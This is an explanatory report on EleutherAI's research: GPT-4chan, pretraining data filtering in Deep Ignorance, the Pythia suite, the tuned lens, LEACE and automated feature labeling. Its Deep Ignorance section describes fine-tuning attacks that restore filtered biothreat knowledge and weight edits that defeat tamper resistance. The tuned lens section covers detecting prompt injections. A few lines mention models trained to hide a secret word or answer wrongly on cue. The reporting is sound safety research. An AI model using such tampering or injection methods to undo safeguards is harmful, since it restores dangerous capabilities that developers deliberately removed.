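The GPT-4chan case supports the critics on two points: one person could adapt an open model for a harmful purpose in about three months, and Hugging Face could not recall the result. Kilcher reasonably argued that GPT-J could already produce hateful text, but The Gradient replied that GPT-4chan saved a would-be troll much of the work. Still, the documented harm was small. That fits EleutherAI's view that models of this size were not catastrophic, but that view left out lesser harms like this one.

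### Deep Ignorance: a model that never learned

Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from its main body of text. The model learns to refuse some requests but keeps the underlying knowledge, and a little fine-tuning can get it to use that knowledge again. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried removing dangerous material from the training text before pretraining. Biderman had the original idea, and Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI and Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute led the work.

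They chose knowledge related to biological threats and measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions are not dangerous in themselves but cover neighboring knowledge. The team filtered the training text in two stages:

1. A program looked for terms from a list of about 6,000. It kept every document with fewer than two of them, which was over 90 percent of the total.
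2. A small language model read the rest and decided which documents were harmless enough to keep.

Even using both stages throughout added less than 1 percent to the computation needed for training. The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens. Only the filtering differed, so they could attribute differences in the results to it. The "strong" filter removed every document the word list flagged. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used the second stage to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

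A model could score above chance on the original test without knowing the material, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent and random guessing gets about 25 percent. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also made a second version of the test, which measured the probability a model assigned to each option separately, without showing the options together.

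| Training text | Threat-related questions, options shown | Threat-related questions, options separate | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

On the second version of the test, the filtered models scored at about chance. On the first, they scored roughly ten points above chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests. Their general ability hardly changed, although the strong filter had removed more than 8 percent of the documents.

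The team then tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the missing subject. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. The team compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Circuit breaking failed after far less fine-tuning, and even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles broke it.

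Casper said in a University of Oxford press release that the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This is too strong, because the filtered models' scores did rise during fine-tuning. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the paper, makes a weaker claim. The researchers expect filtering to resist tampering for a while, but not to withstand unlimited good data, and they hope it will stop people who have little data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the 10,000-step attack took little computation, about 17 hours on two GPUs. Good text on a dangerous subject may be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and are only fairly harmless stand-ins.

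Another weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. When the team supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped, so the two methods work well together, but no combination withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The experiments used fairly small models without chat training and tested them only with multiple-choice questions.

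Filtering would probably not have prevented GPT-4chan. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data with poor results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for scientific knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, than for toxicity, because a model needs no special facts to be rude or hateful. A user can teach a model to behave that way with a collection of forum posts.

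The team released its code and models but withheld the dataset of filtered text as a precaution. This is an example of the selective publishing Leahy had described three years earlier.

### What followed in 2026

O'Brien and colleagues presented the work at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, and others began testing the idea on different subjects. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) covers models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was greater in larger models.

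Filtering has not worked everywhere. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one version ineffective for gpt-oss, and that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. Cybersecurity may be especially difficult, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. The AI company Thinking Machines still listed the filters as an open problem in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, because it is hard to find the dangerous documents without also removing a lot of ordinary science. One improvement, according to the January 2026 issue of the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*, is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents.

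Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a step to filtering, using medical knowledge as a harmless test subject. They trained a model on filtered text and, at intervals, reversed the usual weight updates to make it worse at predicting medical text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring the missing knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues had tried a loosely similar approach, adding documents with false biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit.

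The most serious challenge to the explanation behind Deep Ignorance came in October. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) altered the weights of two Deep Ignorance models without changing their outputs, then fine-tuned the models on the subject that had been filtered out. After fine-tuning, the altered filtered model was 8.7 percentage points more accurate than the original filtered model. A different alteration made the unfiltered model 17.3 points less accurate after fine-tuning. How quickly a model relearns a subject therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, not only on its training data. Filtering may still be the best protection available, but a developer cannot assume that a model will resist retraining just because it was never trained on the material.

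The Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator, which EleutherAI runs with FAR.AI, is meant for this kind of work. EleutherAI's home page lists no projects or results from it. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI co-wrote Casper and colleagues' list of open problems. FAR.AI does have money to expand. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports funding commitments of that amount for 2025, for FAR.AI's research and field-building.

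## What can researchers learn from the Pythia models?

Pythia is a set of language models that EleutherAI trained so that researchers could study how a model changes as it learns. Anyone can download each model as it was at 154 points in its training and look up the text it had processed by then. Researchers have used the models to find out when abilities appear, which text produces them, and whether a second model trained the same way would turn out the same. The models are too small and too old to show much about how current AI assistants behave. But small models take little compute to retrain, and retraining is the most direct way to test how a piece of training text affects a model.

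### How the suite is built

Before Pythia, researchers who wanted to study how a model learns had few suitable public models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, checked six existing model families and found none suitable. BLOOM had at least 8 public checkpoints per model, Meta's OPT had 2, and GPT-2 and T5 had only the finished model. EleutherAI's own earlier models had at least 30, but its volunteers had trained them with different code and slightly different data, so a difference between a small model and a large one might have had nothing to do with size.

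The team designed Pythia to rule out such explanations:

| Design choice | What it helps a researcher find out |
|---|---|
| Eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Whether a behavior appears only in larger models |
| The same text in the same order for every size | Whether size alone explains a difference |
| Two versions of the Pile, one with near-duplicate documents removed | What repeated text does to a model |
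| 154 checkpoints per model | When a behavior appears |
| Public code, settings and training data | What the model would have learned from different text |

The team valued consistency above performance. For example, it used one layer design throughout, although other developers advised against that design for models with fewer than 6 billion parameters. To the team's surprise, the models did about as well as OPT models of the same size. Removing near-duplicates from the training data had no clear benefit on standard tests, contrary to what most earlier papers had found.

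At each training step, a model processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. Over 143,000 steps, it processes 299,892,736,000 tokens, about as many as GPT-3 did. This is slightly less than one pass through the original Pile and about one and a half passes through the smaller version. The team saved one checkpoint before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one at every thousandth step, for a total of 154. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes quickly at the start.

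In the preliminary version of Pythia, some models were trained with larger batches than others, and the two largest followed a different schedule for shrinking their updates. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite to remove these differences and replaced the old version in March 2023. Training all 16 models twice took 544,280 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, which Stability AI supplied. A 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 GPU-hours, and a 70-million-parameter one took 510.

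### Finding what a model had just read

Suppose a Pythia model fails a test at step 2,000 and passes it at step 3,000. A researcher can look for the cause as follows:

1. Download the two checkpoints and confirm the difference.
2. Download the Pile in the order in which the models processed it.
3. Run EleutherAI's viewing tool for steps 2,000 to 3,000. It saves the training sequences as lists of token numbers, which the researcher can turn back into text.
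4. Search the text for anything related to the behavior.
5. Resume training from step 2,000 with that text removed or altered, and see whether the behavior still appears.

The last step matters because a thousand training steps cover about a million sequences, and a search of them will nearly always find something that looks relevant. It is also the hardest step, because resuming training exactly requires the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm keeps of its past updates. According to a copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the optimizer state is available for the final training step, and researchers can email EleutherAI to request the others.

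Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did a version of this experiment on induction heads. These are parts of a model that continue repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in a text and "A" comes up again, an induction head makes "B" more likely. Chen and colleagues took four models with 14 to 160 million parameters and examined the period of training in which these heads form. For each training sample z, they estimated how a little extra weight on that sample would have changed the head:

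influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

L(z) is the model's loss on the sample, and f measures how well the head does its job. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the change in the head's weights that raises a quantity fastest. H describes the curvature of the loss, and so how far the weights would move. Calculating H exactly would take too much compute, so the researchers approximated it.

They then retrained the models without the most influential samples, at most 10 percent of the total, and the heads formed late or weakly. When they duplicated those samples instead, the heads formed sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were repetitive text such as XML, LaTeX and database entries, and one was a meaningless string of letters repeated over and over.

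The influential samples were spread evenly through the period, even though induction heads appear quite suddenly. Samples from several hundred steps earlier or later also worked, and the heads continued to develop when Chen and colleagues ignored 95 percent of the samples in the crucial window. The heads seem to form once a model has processed enough text of the right kind. A researcher who read only the last batches before a behavior appeared could easily mistake ordinary text for its cause.

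The checkpoints are also too far apart to answer some questions. In *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) retrained the 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000 and every 200 up to step 10,000. From step 2,000 onward, the new model's loss stayed within 0.056 of the original's. At step 1,000 the two losses differed by 0.287, so the earliest part of the new run does not closely match that of the original.

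### Three experiments in the original paper

To show what the suite made possible, Biderman and colleagues ran experiments on gender bias, memorization and word frequency.

**Gender bias.** Researchers took four Pythia models from shortly before the end of training and trained them on the remaining 7 percent of the text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They also tried this for the last 21 percent with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. Since everything else stayed the same, they could attribute any change to the pronouns. Retraining the 6.9-billion-parameter model on only the last 7 percent takes about 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 33,500 for a full run.

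In one test, WinoBias, a model is given a sentence about two people, such as a mover and a librarian, and picks "him" or "her" to replace one of them. The retrained models chose the stereotypical pronoun less often at every model size, and the largest switched from usually choosing it to usually choosing the opposite. The models also showed less bias on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a milder version. Retraining hardly reduced their general language ability.

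The experiment clearly shows that text seen late in training can change these scores, but it is less certain that the models became fairer. On WinoBias, a score of 50 percent counts as unbiased, and a model could get close to that by answering "her" every time. Training on text with few masculine pronouns might well teach a model to do so. Biderman and colleagues also could not tell whether the CrowS-Pairs scores rose and fell during training because the models changed or because the test was unreliable.

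**Memorization.** Several members of the team expected a model to memorize text better if it came late in training, because the model would have less time to absorb it into its general knowledge. They tested this by giving the models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and checking whether the models reproduced the next 32 exactly. The memorized sequences were spread evenly through training. Their number per batch closely followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that occur at random at a constant average rate. The team concluded that the order of the training data made little difference to memorization.

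Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, used the same models and found that order did matter. They defined memorization as the difference between how well a model predicts a text and how well it would have predicted it without training on it. Nobody can observe the second quantity for a text that was in the training data, so they estimated it from 2,000 sequences the models had never trained on:

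memorization = (change on trained text) − (change on unseen text)

Lesci and colleagues measured both changes, on the batch and on unseen text, from just before the model trained on the batch. If its score rises by 5 points on the batch and 3 on unseen text over the same period, the model would have gained 3 points anyway, and the other 2 are memorization. They applied this method to about 14,300 training sequences at 96 checkpoints. Text seen early in training had a stronger immediate effect, but the models forgot much of it. By the end of the first pass through the data, the models had memorized the most recent text best. Lesci and colleagues think this is because updates shrink during training, so later ones overwrite less of what the model has just learned.

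They suggest that the results differ because the two teams used different measures and statistics. This seems plausible, since Biderman and colleagues counted only exact copies of 32 tokens, while Lesci and colleagues measured small average changes in probability, which can show weaker traces of a text. Despite their different results, both teams suggest putting sensitive text early in training. Biderman and colleagues thought developers could then notice a problem before the run ended, and Lesci and colleagues thought the model would forget more of the text.

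**Word frequency.** Models tend to answer questions better when the relevant words are common in their training text. The team wanted to know when in training this effect begins and at what model size. In one test, models had to multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50 after seeing four worked examples. For each checkpoint, the team counted how often the first number had occurred in the training text up to then. The table shows how much more accurate the models were with the most common tenth of these numbers than with the rarest tenth, in percentage points.

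| Training step | 160 million parameters | 1 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

Biderman and colleagues describe a "phase change" after step 65,000, when the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show the link between frequency and accuracy. These figures look more like a gradual widening, since the gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was already 34 points at step 39,000. The difference between large and small models is much clearer, though it arises partly because the small ones could barely multiply. The experiment also doesn't show that frequency causes the higher accuracy, since common numbers such as 2 and 10 are easier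 to multiply by.

### Would another training run give the same result?

Each of these experiments used one training run per size and dataset, so any finding might be an accident of that run. A training run begins with random weights and randomly shuffled text, both determined by a number called the seed. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a team that included Biderman and Schoelkopf trained nine new versions of each of five models, ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters, and changed only the seed. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size, and the 45 new ones added almost 7,000 checkpoints.

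Average accuracy was usually about the same for every seed. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy fell. Models also learned basic information about language, such as parts of speech, in the same period of training, mostly between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

The runs agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for two models that agree only as often as chance and 1 for two that always agree. Kappa stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end. If chance agreement were 25 percent, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer to 62.5 percent of the questions. A researcher can therefore be fairly confident that a small Pythia model's average score is typical, but not that its answer to a particular question is.

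They also looked for early signs of a failing run by tracking statistics of the weights. The two bad runs departed from the normal pattern long before their accuracy dropped. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, which is too late to save much computing time. They also fit it to only ten runs, two of them very bad, so this is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

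The timing of a single ability can vary more than average accuracy. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used the ten seeds to find when models learn to repeat a sequence. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it. All ten learned it at 160 and 410 million parameters, but at different points in training. The study used binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle checkpoint and discards half of the range. This needs at most eight tests instead of 154, but it works only if a model keeps an ability once it has learned it, which isn't always the case. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), the 70-million-parameter Pythia model's induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by the time it had processed 67 billion tokens.

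Other findings hold up well across runs. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training in which models do worse than chance on a test where one name occurs twice. In nine runs at 160 million parameters, accuracy at this stage averaged 27.7 percent. Replacing the second occurrence of that name weakened the models' preference for the wrong answer in all nine. Three of the runs had a different seed, three had only a different data order and three had only different starting weights, so none of these differences alone can explain the effect.

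A model's behavior can also stay similar while the mechanism behind it changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tracks how models learn to match verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys are". The ten 410-million-parameter models had a median accuracy of 96.9 percent by step 2,000 and 91.7 percent at the end of training. But the circuit, the set of components that perform this task, kept losing components for much of the remaining training. Someone who examined only the finished model would find a smaller circuit than the one that first performed the task.

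### How widely do researchers use it?

EleutherAI's instructions for Pythia, as copied by Ecosyste.ms in March 2025, list 27 papers whose research would have been harder or impossible with other organizations' models. EleutherAI marks five as its own, including one on the tuned lens, a method for reading a model's predictions at its intermediate layers. People elsewhere wrote the other 22. The papers cover models' internals, learning during training, the effects of training data, and security. EleutherAI chose the papers and included none from after 2024, so the list is a better guide to the variety of Pythia's uses than to their number.

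Researchers were still using the suite in 2026. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five Pythia models because their training text and tokenizer are public, which made it possible to count how often each token occurred in training. *Logic Before Language* (2026) credits Pythia and OLMo, a later series from the Allen Institute for AI, with letting researchers study all of pretraining instead of only the final model. In November 2023, EleutherAI added versions with 14 and 31 million parameters because interpretability researchers had asked for models smaller than the original eight for work on sparse autoencoders.

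The download figures are large but hard to interpret. The Hugging Face page for the smallest of the original models, EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, has shown 526,447 downloads in a month, and the page for one of the new seeds, EleutherAI's *pythia 160m seed1*, has shown 21,831. There are probably far fewer researchers than downloads, because programs can download the same model many times and developers often use a tiny model to check that their software works. The figure for the new seed may be a better indication of research use, since few people would want that model for anything else.

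### Small, old and not an assistant

Pythia models are weak by current standards, so researchers cannot use them to study abilities that none of them have. The 70-million-parameter model scored 25.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, and 0.3 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The larger models do better, but all of them trained on about 300 billion tokens. One of the Comma models that Kandpal and colleagues released in 2025 trained on two trillion, and commercial models have trained on far more.

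The models also only continue text, and they work only in English. EleutherAI did not train them to follow instructions or hold a conversation, and it says in the model card that they are not suitable for products that people interact with. Much current safety research is about what happens after pretraining, when developers teach a model to refuse requests, reason at length or act as an agent. A researcher can fine-tune a Pythia model to do some of this, but the 154 checkpoints cover only pretraining.

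According to the website Pythia Paths, EleutherAI mistakenly offered models trained on the version of the Pile without near-duplicates as its standard 14- and 31-million-parameter models. EleutherAI corrected the error in late February 2026. Anyone who had compared the earlier files with the nine new seeds at the same size was comparing models that differed in data as well as seed.

EleutherAI counts OLMo, the main alternative to Pythia, among the projects that Pythia inspired, along with Amber and K2-65B from the LLM360 project. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most models come without extra seeds or checkpoints, and suggests Pythia and OLMo 2 to researchers who want to know whether a finding applies beyond one model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* found that in Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token appeared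 before models learned to copy repeated sequences. It found the same order in two generations of OLMo, which have a different design, tokenizer and training data, so the order is not specific to Pythia.

OLMo-style models are also better for comparing datasets. Pythia was trained on only two versions of the same collection, while DataDecide, a suite of OLMo-style models with a billion parameters, covers 25 mixtures of training text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) uses DataDecide to see how the choice of text affects bias and ten Pythia runs to see how much bias varies by chance.

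Pythia's advantage is that its smallest models take so little compute to train. When Chen and colleagues applied their method to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, they could list the most influential samples but lacked the resources to retrain the models without them. They had tested cause and effect only on Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. OLMo is probably better for studying how a more modern model learns, but a university group may still have to use models as small as Pythia's for experiments that require dozens of training runs.

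## Which interpretability methods did EleutherAI develop?

EleutherAI is best known for three interpretability methods. The tuned lens (2023) shows what a model would predict at each of its layers. LEACE (2023) removes a concept, such as gender, from a model's activations. It has a mathematical proof, though the proof covers less than the usual description of the method suggests. An automated pipeline (2024) uses a language model to label millions of features, the simpler parts into which sparse autoencoders break activations. The labels are cheap to produce but often imprecise. EleutherAI's researchers also trained "quirky" models, which give wrong answers on cue, to test whether someone could still find the right answers inside them.

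### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the activation it receives:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the activation that enters layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is that layer's calculation. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation to a standard size (Norm) and multiplies it by a matrix, W_U, to get a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities.

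In 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried applying this last step to the middle layers of GPT-2. The method became known as the logit lens:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) · W_U

The results usually made sense and moved toward the final prediction from layer to layer. Given the words "GPT-3, an aut", GPT-2's earlier layers seemed to point to "autoreceptor" and its later layers to the correct word, "autoregressive".

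The logit lens works only if the middle layers store information in the format that the output step uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in many models they don't. The paper came from the stalled project that Nora Belrose had taken over on EleutherAI's server. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. With BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the last token the model had read. It also favored some words over others. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its predictions averaged over many texts differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

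The tuned lens corrects the activation before the output step:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = Norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W_U

The matrix A_ℓ converts layer ℓ's format into the last layer's, and the vector b_ℓ adds what the remaining layers would add on average.

A toy model with a vocabulary of two words shows the difference. Ignoring the rescaling, its output step takes the first number in an activation as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "London". If the activation at a middle layer is (1, 2), the logit lens gives "Paris" a probability of 27 percent and "London" 73 percent. But suppose this layer stores the two scores in the opposite order, and later layers usually add 1 to the score for "Paris". The tuned lens corrects for both by swapping the numbers and adding (1, 0). The result is (3, 1), which gives "Paris" a probability of 88 percent.

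Nobody has to know the format in advance, because A_ℓ and b_ℓ come from training. The researchers leave the model unchanged, run text through it and adjust the correction to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction p and the lens's prediction q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and it is 0 when the two predictions are identical. If the toy model's final prediction were 90 percent "Paris", the divergence would be 1.28 bits for the logit lens and less than 0.01 for the tuned lens. Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's prediction rather than the token that came next, because the lens might otherwise learn patterns in language that the model hadn't learned. Training a full set of corrections took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. A set trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also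 worked well on Vicuna, a chat model that other developers made from LLaMA.

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens on all the models they tested. But because the lens is trained to match the model's final output, it may learn to use information in an early layer that the model itself doesn't use. To check, they identified the directions in the activations that affected the lens most, then erased each of them from the model. At layer 18 of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, directions that affected the lens more also tended to affect the model more, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens relies on information the model uses, but it doesn't show that the model has already reached the lens's prediction at that layer.

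"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tries to detect prompt injections, which are messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions. The experiment ran Pythia 12B on nine sets of test questions, with and without an instruction to print a wrong answer, and recorded how the model's predictions changed across its layers. A detector trained only on normal prompts spotted the attacks almost perfectly on five of the nine sets. But a simpler method, which checks the activations at one middle layer, did at least as well on eight of them, so the tuned lens is probably more useful for understanding a model than for detecting attacks on it.

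Researchers still use the logit lens, which needs no training. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then recovered the word with both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders.

### What LEACE can and cannot erase

A lens shows what information an activation contains, but the model may not use all of it. One way to test whether the model uses a piece of information is to remove it and see how the model's behavior changes. It is hard to remove the information completely without damaging anything else.

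Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, solved a version of this problem exactly. Their method, least-squares concept erasure, is aimed at linear predictors, which multiply each number in an activation by a weight and add up the results. Let X be the activation and Z the concept, for example the gender of the person a text describes. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

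1. No linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.
2. E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i, so the average activation is the same for every class.
3. Cov(X, Z) = 0, so no coordinate of the activation is correlated with the concept.

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Logistic regression, for example, minimizes a convex loss. With a convex loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class can't be lower than its loss on the class's average activation. So if every class has the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than one that makes the same guess every time.

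Erasing a concept therefore means moving the class averages to the same point. Many edits do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, as measured by average squared distance:

LEACE(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

From right to left, the formula works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation from x.
2. Multiply by W, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and their coordinates are uncorrelated.
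3. Apply P, which keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept.
4. Undo the rescaling with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original x.

LEACE needs only averages and covariances, so it requires no training by trial and error. For a concept with two classes, it removes at most one direction from the rescaled activations. For 18 parts of speech, it removed 17 dimensions from BERT, an older Google language model. An earlier method, INLP, removed 360 dimensions and still left some of the part-of-speech information behind.

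The theorem leaves several gaps. Suppose an activation is a single number. In class A it is +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, and in class B it is always 0. Both classes average 0, so LEACE would change nothing, but checking whether the number is 0 still identifies the class. If the classes are equally common, even a linear rule that guesses A whenever the number is above 0.5 is right 87.5 percent of the time. Logistic regression would not find this rule, because it has no advantage under a convex loss. The paper's summary, that LEACE stops "all linear classifiers" from detecting a concept, is therefore too strong. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also points out that a linear score can still tend to rank one class above the other when their averages are equal.

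Two groups can also have equal averages overall but different averages within a subgroup, which probably explains one result in the original paper. The researchers used BERT to turn short biographies into activations, then erased gender. Logistic regression could no longer predict a person's gender better than chance, while the accuracy of a classifier that predicted professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. Within a profession, the typical difference between how often it classified men and women correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations. LEACE had equalized the averages for men and women across all the biographies, but not within individual professions such as nursing or surgery. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* contrasts LEACE's overall condition with a stricter one that applies within each class of the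 task.

### How much do models rely on parts of speech?

One experiment in *LEACE* removed information about parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of a language model. The team calls this concept scrubbing. Because changing one layer affects all the later ones, they fitted and applied LEACE to the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next layer, and repeated the process. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions. They also tried SAL, an earlier method that guarantees the same kind of erasure but doesn't adjust for correlations between directions. The table shows how many bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, and lower is better.

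| Model | Unchanged | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information harmed the models a great deal, while erasing random directions did almost no harm. The team took this as strong evidence that models rely heavily on part-of-speech information. They also noted that anyone using only SAL would have overestimated the information's importance.

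LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on a concept. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B did worse than a method that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still use a text's topic to predict words, so scrubbing probably damaged other information as well. The team said that concept scrubbing needed more validation, especially on concepts narrower than parts of speech. They also doubted that anyone could find a general method for nonlinear erasure that left the rest of an activation intact, since a network could in principle store a concept in encrypted form.

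Other researchers have built on the linear version. SPLINCE, a successor, erases a concept while preserving the activation's covariance with a task the user cares about. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) treats LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a broader framework. In November 2026, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* still used LEACE as its main method for overall erasure.

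### Labeling millions of features

Concept erasure requires a researcher to choose a concept in advance, whereas sparse autoencoders produce features that someone then has to interpret. A single autoencoder can have millions of features, far too many for people to label by hand.

OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open and cheaper version for autoencoder features, and released the code as a library called Delphi. It works in three steps:

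1. Run 10 million tokens of web text through the model, and record where each feature is active.
2. Show Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 40 short excerpts in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask it for a brief description.
3. Give a language model the description and some new excerpts, and test how well it can tell where the feature is active.

In simulation, the older method for the third step, the model predicts how strongly the feature activates at every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that distinguishing text that activates a feature from text that doesn't matters more, since each feature is inactive at almost every token. They devised four tests of this that need less compute than simulation, and compared all five methods with people's ratings of 81 descriptions.

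| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens fit the description | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predicts the feature's strength at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Picks the excerpts that activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Checks whether the description makes the excerpt easier to predict | not given | 0.34 |
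| Embedding | Measures how similar the description and excerpt are | $50 | 0.32 |

These costs are for Llama 3.1 70B, except for embedding, which uses a much smaller model. The simulation figure is for scoring a whole excerpt at once, which many commercial services don't allow. Scoring token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,100. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing a million descriptions at $200, which is probably too low, because the excerpts alone would cost more than twice that at the price they assume for scoring.

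The descriptions were clearly better than random ones, but far from exact. Half of the test excerpts activated the feature, so a random description scored about 51 percent. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median description scored 76 percent on fuzzing and 74 percent on detection. Descriptions of individual neurons scored at best 62 and 59 percent. The highest medians, 81 and 83 percent, came from an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. For 100 of the features, descriptions written by people scored about the same as those by Llama 3.1 70B on fuzzing and detection, and better on simulation. Many of the errors may therefore come from features that are hard to put into words, rather than from a weak labeling model.

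The labels also depend on which excerpts the labeling model sees. On average, a wider selection worked better than only the excerpts with the strongest activations. For one feature, the model saw only the strongest excerpts and described a buffer that separates or protects things. With the wider selection, it also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and its detection score rose from 74 to 93 percent. For another feature, the wider selection obscured a pattern about food, and the score fell from 89 to 54 percent.

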